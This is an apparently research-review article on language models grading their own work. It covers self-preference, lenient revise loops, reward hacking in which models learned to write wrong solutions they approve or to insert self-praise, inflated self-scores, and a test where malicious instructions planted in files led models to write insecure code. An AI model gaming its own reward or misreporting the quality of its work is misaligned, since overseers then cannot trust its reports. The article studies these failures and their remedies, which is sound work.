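Across all 12 models, the rank correlation (ρ) between the two columns was −0.60, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Selecting the model that reported the fewest unsupported claims would have picked Qwen3-8B, which made the most. Seven of the 12 models reported more over-inference than the judge found, so the models were not generally lenient.

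The correlation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.90 to +0.06, and Sun and colleagues call it exploratory. It also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models with the lowest self-reported rates. Without them, the published figures give a ρ of about −0.33, which is weak evidence with only ten models. It is safer to conclude that self-reported rates are useless for choosing between models than that developers should pick the model with the highest self-reported rate.

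Yet the audits were informative about each model's own work. For every model, the researchers tested how well its self-reported rate identified the half of its 900 responses that the judge considered worse. The AUROC ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and exceeded 0.75 for nine of the 12 models.

Both results can hold because models differ in how strictly they label. Suppose a lenient model writes two responses in which 40% and 60% of the claims are unsupported, but labels only 10% and 20% as unsupported. A strict model writes two in which 30% and 50% are unsupported, but labels 45% and 65% as unsupported. Each model's labels correctly rank its own two responses. But the labels rank the two models incorrectly, since the lenient model's average is 15% and the strict model's is 55%, while the true averages are 50% and 40%.

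The AUROC may slightly overstate the audits' accuracy. The judge found over-inference in 58% of claims about apartments but only 27% of those in gift recommendations, so a model could score fairly well simply by recognising which tasks tend to produce over-inference. The test also ranked whole responses, so it doesn't show how well a model would identify individual claims to delete.

### Revising until the grader approves

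In a draft-and-revise loop, the model writes a draft, a grader (often the same model) judges it, and the model revises it until the grader approves. With no limit on the number of rounds, a run on the 20 proposals always ends with all of them passing, however bad the grader is.

Suppose that good drafts always pass, that each revision repairs half of the flawed drafts, and that the grader's verdicts are independent from round to round. Let *P* be the chance that a flawed draft eventually leaves the loop repaired. The grader must first reject it, which happens with a probability equal to the TNR. The revision then either repairs it or leaves it flawed, in which case its chance is *P* again:

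*P* = TNR × (½ + ½*P*), so *P* = TNR ÷ (2 − TNR).

For the 12 flawed and 8 sound proposals, this gives:

| TNR | Flawed drafts that leave repaired | Sound proposals at the end (of 20) | Average checks per flawed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 9.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 67% | 16.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 18.9 | 2.8 |

The loop with the most lenient grader finishes soonest, which could easily be mistaken for efficiency. A better reviser wouldn't help much, because it revises only the drafts the grader rejects. A grader with a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.25 would send only 25% of flawed drafts for revision, so the other 75% would stay flawed even if every revision succeeded.

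The independence assumption matters here too. If the grader always catches a quarter of the flaws and never catches the rest, 25% of the flawed drafts are repaired instead of 14%, because the grader catches any flaw it can detect every time. Real graders are probably somewhere in between.

Strict self-grading isn't enough if the model doesn't then fix the problems it finds. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly responded to harsh self-reviews by adding caveats instead.

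In an older experiment, models repeatedly revised their own work, and their grades rose but the work didn't improve. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; Wenda Xu also led the benchmark study) had six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini, revise their work for ten rounds. In the translation task, each model listed the errors in its translation and lost points for each one, down to a minimum of −25. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

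In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that were no longer diabetic as saying that healthy rats were developing diabetes. GPT-4 and a human rater both scored the translation −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 had changed "he added" to "he elaborated", but the error about diabetes remained. The human score was still −11, while GPT-4 now gave itself 0, a perfect score.

A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds, and found no measurable improvement. The gap between a model's score and the student's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

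Xu and colleagues call this self-bias, but they didn't check whether the models graded other people's translations just as leniently, so it could be general leniency. Some of the growth may also come from the loop's rule of keeping only higher scores. If scores vary at random, that rule will make them drift upwards even when the grader has no bias.

The loop did help with a simpler task, writing a text that used about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first drafts and about 20% of its fifth-round drafts, after which progress stopped. A missing word is easier to spot than a mistranslation, but the models still overestimated their improvement.

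There is less evidence on current models. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites work in which a grader's scores kept rising as output quality fell. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose score went up after a change with no meaningful content.

A false pass can also persist in a model's memory. In a pilot, Sun and colleagues had models update a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 recorded early that one user had an "urban professional lifestyle" and kept this after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The five models that added guesses fastest removed at most 5% of them per round. However, the pilot covered only two invented users, and the prompt told the models to keep what they had already stored.

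### Training on the model's own approval

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a prompt, each response gets a score (the *reward*), and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A program can score the response to a maths problem by checking the answer. No program can check a study proposal like that, so a developer can instead use a rubric reward, which is the share of the rubric's criteria that a grader marks as met, often with more weight on the important ones. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria and a proposal meets all of them except having a comparison group. It should get 0.75, but if the grader wrongly marks the comparison group as present, it gets 1.0, and training makes proposals like it more common.

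A grader that passes everything is useless for training but not especially harmful, because every response gets the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. A constant preference for its own work also largely cancels out when all the candidates are its own, as when a model picks the best five of its own proposals. Self-grades do damage when the grader is more lenient towards some flaws than others.

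Suppose a hypothetical grader passes 90% of sound proposals and rejects 80% of ordinary flawed ones, but rejects only 5% of flawed proposals that use rigorous-sounding vocabulary. If 5% of flawed proposals use that vocabulary, the grader's true negative rate (TNR), the share of all flawed proposals it rejects, is about 76%. But those proposals pass 95% of the time, more often than sound ones, so training favours them. If every flawed proposal eventually uses that vocabulary, the same grader's TNR falls to 5%. A TNR measured before training may therefore be a poor predictor of the grader's performance afterwards.

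*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence, because the model's own evaluations set its reward. This training considerably improved the model's reasoning accuracy at first, so self-grades have some value as a training signal. But when the researchers kept training far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would approve, and its reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the problems.

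Giving the evaluator the true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping early also avoids it, but a developer needs a reliable measure of accuracy to know when to stop. Such a measure is easy to get for maths, but for research proposals the developer may have only the reward, which would have looked excellent throughout the collapse.

Other studies have found the same pattern with separate graders. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Qwen3.5-27B as a judge with known biases, including one towards responses that praise themselves. In most settings, the biased judge's reward kept rising after the reward without the bias had stalled or begun to fall. This did not happen in two settings, perhaps because the models there rarely produced the behaviour that the judge favoured. That explanation fits the example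 above, since training can only reinforce behaviour that a model already sometimes produces.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) warns that a model trained to predict how software will respond to an agent's actions can learn to insert praise for itself into its predictions. This raises the judge's score without making the predictions any better, so the developers based part of the reward on rules that praise can't affect.

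Some developers skip the rewards and simply train on the outputs that the model approved. The grader from the worked example removes so few flawed proposals that the model would mostly be learning to repeat what it already did. (Rewards can also train a model to grade itself accurately, but only if something else supplies the right verdicts.)

### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Self-grades have also entered the public debate about how fast AI is developing. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the research organisation Epoch AI designed the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level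 prompt while a person supervises.

Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and AI had done the work, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

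This differs from self-filtering because the grader judged how much Claude did, not how well. But the boundary between AL3 and AL4 can still be read generously, and nearly two thirds of the work fell just below it. Mistaking one in ten AL3 tasks for AL4 would add six or seven percentage points to the AL4 share.

The rise since February is harder to explain by leniency. If the same grader assessed both months, it rated less than 1% of February's work AL4, so it can't have been giving out that rating indiscriminately. February's tasks may have been easier to grade, though, if most were far below the boundary. Leniency could plausibly turn 20% into 26%, but it probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

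METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since examined Anthropic's pace, though not the index itself. Chan and Huamani describe its November 2026 review in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the acceleration came from AI. It cautioned that this might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

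Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. To check the 26% figure, outsiders would need ratings of a random sample of the tasks from people who haven't seen Claude's ratings. They could then estimate the grader's true positive and true negative rates and correct the figure as they would any other pass rate.

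## What makes self-grading stricter?

Correcting a pass rate gives a better estimate of how many proposals are sound, but it doesn't remove any of the flawed ones. To remove them, the grader has to reject more flawed proposals, preferably without rejecting more sound ones. The easiest thing to change is the request. Using a new conversation or another model takes a little more effort, a panel of graders takes several times as much computation, and most users can't train a model.

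### Changing the request

If a researcher decides what counts as rigorous before seeing the proposals, the model has less room to loosen the standard until everything meets it. Anthropic's harness used a similar approach. Before each stretch of coding, the builder proposed what it would make and how to check it, then revised this "contract" with the grader until they agreed. One contract had 27 criteria for a game-level editor. Rajasekaran doesn't report how the harness performed without contracts, so their contribution is unknown.

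There is much better evidence that having a rubric at all helps. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, concludes that a rubric written for the task improves graders' agreement with people more than anything else does. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that without a rubric, graders gave exam answers higher scores and disagreed more with each other. With a rubric, small, cheap graders gave the same scores as expensive ones.

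However, the official answer accounted for nearly all of the rubric's effect in that experiment, and a study proposal has no official answer. The AMSTAR 2 result is more encouraging for proposals, since step-by-step instructions brought the model much closer to human reviewers without an official answer. None of this shows whether it matters that the researcher writes the rubric before the model does the work.

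The wording of the criteria may matter too. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that graders favoured their own work more on negative criteria, which describe a fault such as being too wordy. This is a small reason to write "the proposal has a comparison group" rather than "the proposal lacks a comparison group". On IFEval, dropping the criteria that graders disagreed about also reduced self-preference. When grading methodological rigour, dropping disputed criteria would do more harm than good if they are the ones that need the most judgment.

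The researcher can also ask the model to quote the sentence that meets each criterion. If a proposal has no comparison group, the model must either fail it on that criterion or give an irrelevant or invented quotation, and a text search would expose an invented one. This should help catch missing features but not inadequate ones. The models that credited a paper for its "sensitivity analyses" could have quoted that phrase. Nobody seems to have measured how this requirement affects a grader's error rates.

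### Forced ranking and quotas

A model asked to rank the proposals, or to keep only the best 8, cannot pass them all. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, tested both methods on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their grader was mostly GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and in the main tests it read only titles and abstracts.

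In one version, the model scored each of 232 papers from 1 to 10. In another, it repeatedly chose the better of two papers, and the Elo formula from chess turned the results into ratings. A win raises a paper's rating by 32 × (1 − *E*), where *E* is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, so beating a stronger paper counts for more. The researchers then stretched the ratings to run from 1 to 10. A paper passed if it scored at least 6, and the reviewers' average scores served as the reference. The published rates imply these counts:

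| Method | Good papers passed (of 92) | Weak papers rejected (of 140) | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each paper | 92 | 6 | 100% | 4% |
| Comparing pairs | 56 | 93 | 61% | 66% |

The two methods ranked the papers about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.41 with the reviewers' scores. Scoring failed as a filter because the model gave 97% of the papers scores between 6 and 8. Comparing pairs spread the scores out, partly because the rescaling always gives the lowest-rated paper a 1, even if every paper is excellent.

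Huang and Zhou then applied a quota to all 11,513 scored submissions, rejecting the lowest-scoring 59.5% to match the share that reviewers had scored below 6. With the quota, scoring papers individually did slightly better than comparing them in pairs (a kappa of 0.112 against 0.079) and needed about a quarter as many calls to the model.

A kappa of 0.112 is very poor. It implies that the quota rejected about 64% of the weak papers and 53% of the good ones, while a lottery would have rejected 59.5% of each. A grader with the same skill, told to keep 8 of the 20 proposals, would keep about 3.7 sound ones on average, and a lottery would keep 3.2. Current models reading whole proposals may do much better. Reviewers also disagree with each other, and one reviewer's kappa against the average of the others was only 0.341.

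The researcher would also have to know the right quota. "Keep the best 8" would throw away 12 good proposals if all 20 were sound, and would keep at least 6 bad ones if only 2 were. Asking for a ranking with no cutoff avoids this, because the researcher can read from the top and stop when the quality drops. The model should rank the proposals rather than score them, because scoring can produce many ties. When GPT-4o-mini scored the 232 papers, 87 tied for first place.

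### Starting a new conversation

Pasting the list into a new conversation removes the earlier turn that the model might defend. The best evidence that this helps is GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, which had the highest AUROC in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the files to make models write insecure code. In one setting, a grader was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the grader's own work. All those patches were insecure, so this second test doesn't measure how much good code a grader would reject in a new conversation. AUROC accounts for both good code rejected and bad code approved.

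Song's results with Claude Opus 4.6 are less clear. Each of 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts contained five planted errors, and Claude reviewed them under several conditions. These are averages per item:

| Review | Planted errors found (of 5) | Other problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| New session | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Original session | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| Second review in the original session | 1.1 | 4.4 |

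The new session found no more errors than the original one, but it reported fewer other problems. Some of those other problems may have been real, since Claude wrote the items. The overall difference between the first two rows wasn't significant, but the new session would have been significantly better if Song had included all three original-session runs. Song excluded one because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files.

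*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which reuses the data, notes that the new session also hid the user's original request, so the comparison changed two things at once. It also describes a follow-up in which a second round of review raised the number of false positives by 62%, so asking the model to look again is a poor substitute for a new conversation.

Grading in a new conversation takes one extra request. It is a sensible default even though the evidence is mixed, particularly because only Khullar's test used the models' own mistakes.

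### Disguising the author

Leaving the author's name out of the prompt does no harm, but it probably doesn't make self-grading much stricter. Saying who wrote the code hardly changed the ratings in Khullar's code experiment, and GPT-5 strongly favoured its own failed code when the prompt named no author.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, disguised models' own answers before the models graded them. Five open models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained their reasoning. Each then chose between its own answer and another model's, in pairs where only one answer was right. When a sixth model replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms, graders became worse at recognising their work. They also chose the right answer more often when their own was wrong. The same swaps had much less effect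 on graders judging two other models' answers, so the synonyms hadn't simply made the answers worse.

They then disguised the answers further by having the grader rewrite the other model's answer, so that both were in the grader's style. This increased self-preference instead of eliminating it. They attribute this to the grader favouring the answer it agrees with when the styles don't differ. If so, disguise can't help a model that believes its own mistake. GPT-5 would have this problem if it misread a programming task twice.

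Roytburg and colleagues applied their swap test to this setup. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points more probability than it gave other models' wrong answers. Small Qwen and Llama models gave their own 6.5 and 7.6 points less, so they had no self-preference that disguising their answers could remove.

Mahbub and Feng's main result also covers only cases where the grader's own answer was wrong. A grader that favors its own answers less might also reject more of its correct ones. And they tested only choices between two answers.

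### Using another model

A model from another family is less likely to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that checking by another family was often more useful than self-checking, because models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they got better at checking other families' solutions but worse at checking their own.

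If another model does the grading, it should come from a different developer. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed about 22% of the failed code written by gpt-oss-120b, an open model also from OpenAI. That is about 12 times the rate for failed code by unrelated models, and more than half the rate for GPT-5's own.

An unrelated grader can still be lenient. Llama 4 Maverick passed 58% of unrelated models' failures on the same benchmark, so replacing GPT-5 with Maverick could easily make the grading more lenient. The researcher should choose a grader primarily by its true negative rate on planted failures and only secondarily by its model family.

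Rajasekaran used separate Claude agents to build and to grade. The grader was still lenient, but he found it far easier to make a separate grader sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. For the design tasks, he gave the grader examples with detailed scores, and for the applications he revised its instructions over several rounds. The grader also had to click through the running application instead of just reading the code.

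Each criterion had a hard threshold, and a stretch of work failed if it scored below any of them, so an attractive page couldn't make up for a broken button. When Rajasekaran asked for a program for making video games, a single agent produced one whose game ignored the player's input, while the full harness produced one whose game he could play. The harness cost over 20 times as much. It also added a planning agent as well as a grader, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grader's contribution. Even with the revised instructions, the grader missed some bugs.

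Anthropic doesn't report how much good work was wrongly rejected, and hard thresholds can reject a lot of it. Suppose a grader correctly passes each criterion 99% of the time and its errors are independent. Good work that must pass 27 criteria would then pass 76% of the time (0.99²⁷). At 95% per criterion, it would pass only 25%. A long rubric with hard thresholds therefore needs a very accurate grader, or a person who reads the rejections.

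When Rajasekaran moved to the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the grader became unnecessary for tasks the builder could do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones.

### Letting the model reason for longer

If leniency came from hasty reading, more reasoning should reduce it. Pombal and colleagues tested this on IFEval by changing how much two models reasoned before each verdict. These are the accuracies and HSPP ratios, where a ratio of 1 means no self-preference:

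| Grader and reasoning setting | Accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low | 90% | 1.71 |
| GPT-5, medium | 91% | 1.48 |
| GPT-5, high | 92% | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, default | 84% | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, low | 92% | 1.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium | 92% | 1.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, high | 92% | 1.63 |

GPT-5's ratio shows no trend, and Sonnet's was higher at every reasoning setting than at its default. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so these results don't establish that reasoning causes self-preference. Sonnet's accuracy did rise by 8 points. A grader's ratio can rise even as it becomes stricter with every model, if the share of failures it passes falls proportionally more for other models than for itself. Reasoning may therefore still be worth using, but not as a remedy for self-preference.

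Khullar's team varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason about the risks of its own code and found no consistent effect on its bias. In some cases more reasoning weakened the bias, possibly because the long reasoning made the conversation look less like the one in which the model had written the code. Roytburg and colleagues also found only limited evidence that asking a grader to reason step by step reduces self-preference.

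### Combining several graders

A panel of graders helps only if some members catch errors that others miss. When Jain and colleagues took a majority vote of their 14 graders, it rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most graders usually passed bad feedback and outvoted the few that objected. Letting any four graders veto a piece of feedback raised the share of invalid feedback rejected to 30.9%, while 95.5% of valid feedback was still accepted.

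Applied to the 20 proposals, these rates give the following averages, beside the grader from the worked example and the strictest single grader in the study:

| Grader | Sound proposals kept (of 8) | Flawed proposals kept (of 12) | Share of the kept list that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 7.7 | 9.0 | 46% |
| Veto by 4 of 14 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 6.7 | 5.6 | 55% |

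Letting 14 graders veto proposals works little better than using one typical grader. A single strict model leaves fewer unsound proposals than either, but it also rejects about one more sound proposal. The researchers required four vetoes for rejection because that threshold gave the best estimate of each model's overall share of valid feedback. A lower threshold would make the filter stricter but would wrongly reject more comments. Even a threshold of one veto would have missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments, because none of the 14 graders rejected them. Any threshold also needs to be tested against some human labels.

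Jain's team got much better results from a regression that used human labels for five models' feedback. It estimated each grader's TPR and TNR, and the true share of valid feedback from each of the 14 models, by finding the values that best fit all 196 pass rates. The largest error in the estimated shares was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the veto and 4.8 for a majority vote after the researchers had repaired missing verdicts.

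The regression improves the estimated pass rate, but it can't replace a filter. It can estimate that about 8 of the 20 proposals are probably sound, but it can't identify which 8. It also assumes that each grader is equally lenient towards every model's work, which self-preference would violate. Labeling the feedback of five models took about 200 hours of human work.

Grading the same list several times with one model is cheaper, but it improves accuracy very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured how strongly a grader's errors repeat across attempts at difficult choices between two answers. The correlation (ρ) was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. A majority vote of five verdicts raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to only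 48.2%.

They predicted the accuracy of such votes closely with a beta-binomial model, which lets the chance of an error vary from item to item. The same model shows what would happen if a researcher graded each proposal three times and rejected it after any failure. If *m* is the grader's average chance of passing a proposal, then

chance of three passes = *m* × (*ms* + 1)/(*s* + 1) × (*ms* + 2)/(*s* + 2), where *s* = 1/ρ − 1.

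For the grader in the worked example, *m* is 0.75 for flawed proposals and 0.96 for sound ones. As an illustration, here are the results with different correlations:

| Correlation between attempts | TNR after three attempts | TPR after three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 58% | 88% |
| 0.70 | 34% | 94% |
| 0.95 | 26% | 96% |

With a correlation of 0.95, three gradings give almost the same result as one. Mixing different models should help more, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

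A mixed panel can still reduce the effect of one member's self-preference. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five graders from different families. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio on GPT-5's failures was 20 when GPT-5 graded alone and 4.2 when the panel graded. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures, it fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the reductions was significant.

A panel in which GPT-5 has one vote of five is still four times as lenient towards GPT-5's code, probably in part because GPT-5's failures are harder for any grader to spot. The graders also passed some of the same bad code. They agreed with each other more than chance would predict even on tests that every model's code had failed, where the right verdict was always "fail".

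Pombal's team credit the panel's success mainly to including accurate graders. Accurate graders may well make better panels, but the team's regression doesn't show this. It predicts the average of the members' individual ratios rather than the panel's own ratio, and that average rises with accuracy. GPT-5 probably explains much of that rise, because it is the most accurate grader on LiveCodeBench and by far the most self-preferring.

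### Training a better grader

Developers can also train a model to give lower scores. *GUIDE* (2025) describes a small model built to advise on research ideas. It gave an average rating of 5.81, compared with 6.04 to 6.40 for three general-purpose models and 5.13 for human reviewers. *PRAIB* (2026), which compares AI reviewers of scientific papers, found that the scores from OpenReviewer, a model trained on real reviews, came closest to the human pattern. OpenReviewer gave a score of 8 only about 2 percentage points more often than people did, while a Qwen model did so 33 points more often.

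Both results concern how generous the scores are, not whether the right papers get low scores. A model could match the human pattern perfectly by assigning the same scores to papers at random. GUIDE's ratings also varied far less than people's (variance 0.22 versus 1.46), so GUIDE may barely distinguish weak ideas from strong ones.

Another approach is to reward a model for accurate reports about itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, using questions about a model's own behaviour, such as how likely it is to answer a problem correctly or whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. Even strong models get some of these questions wrong. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a simple maths problem and predicted that a short misleading statement wouldn't change their answer. With the statement added, GPT-5.5 answered wrongly in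 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini in all 10.

To make training data, the researchers ran each model with and without such changes and recorded what happened. They then used reinforcement learning to reward predictions that matched the record. This improved overall skill in three open model families, and some of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the training. The models may have learned how language models generally behave rather than gained insight into themselves, but the difference may not matter to a user who needs accurate reports.

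Accuracy would overstate the skill of a model that always predicted no change, just as it overstates the skill of a lenient grader when most of the work is good. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a dummy model that uses only the overall rates, and give a skill score of zero to any model that does no better. By that measure, a grader that passes every proposal or rejects every proposal has no skill, however good the proposals are.

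OpenAI has worked on training models to *confess*, meaning to report honestly on what they have done. Khullar and colleagues point out that this kind of monitoring implicitly presents the work as the model's own, a framing that made graders more lenient in their experiments. They didn't test models trained to confess, and such training might well overcome the bias.

For rigour, the main obstacle is getting correct verdicts to train on. Zeng's team could generate theirs automatically by running the model again to see whether its prediction was right. That method can't show whether a study design is sound, so a developer would need experts to judge many proposals. These would have to include both sound and flawed proposals from the model itself, or the training could turn a grader that passes everything into one that rejects too much.
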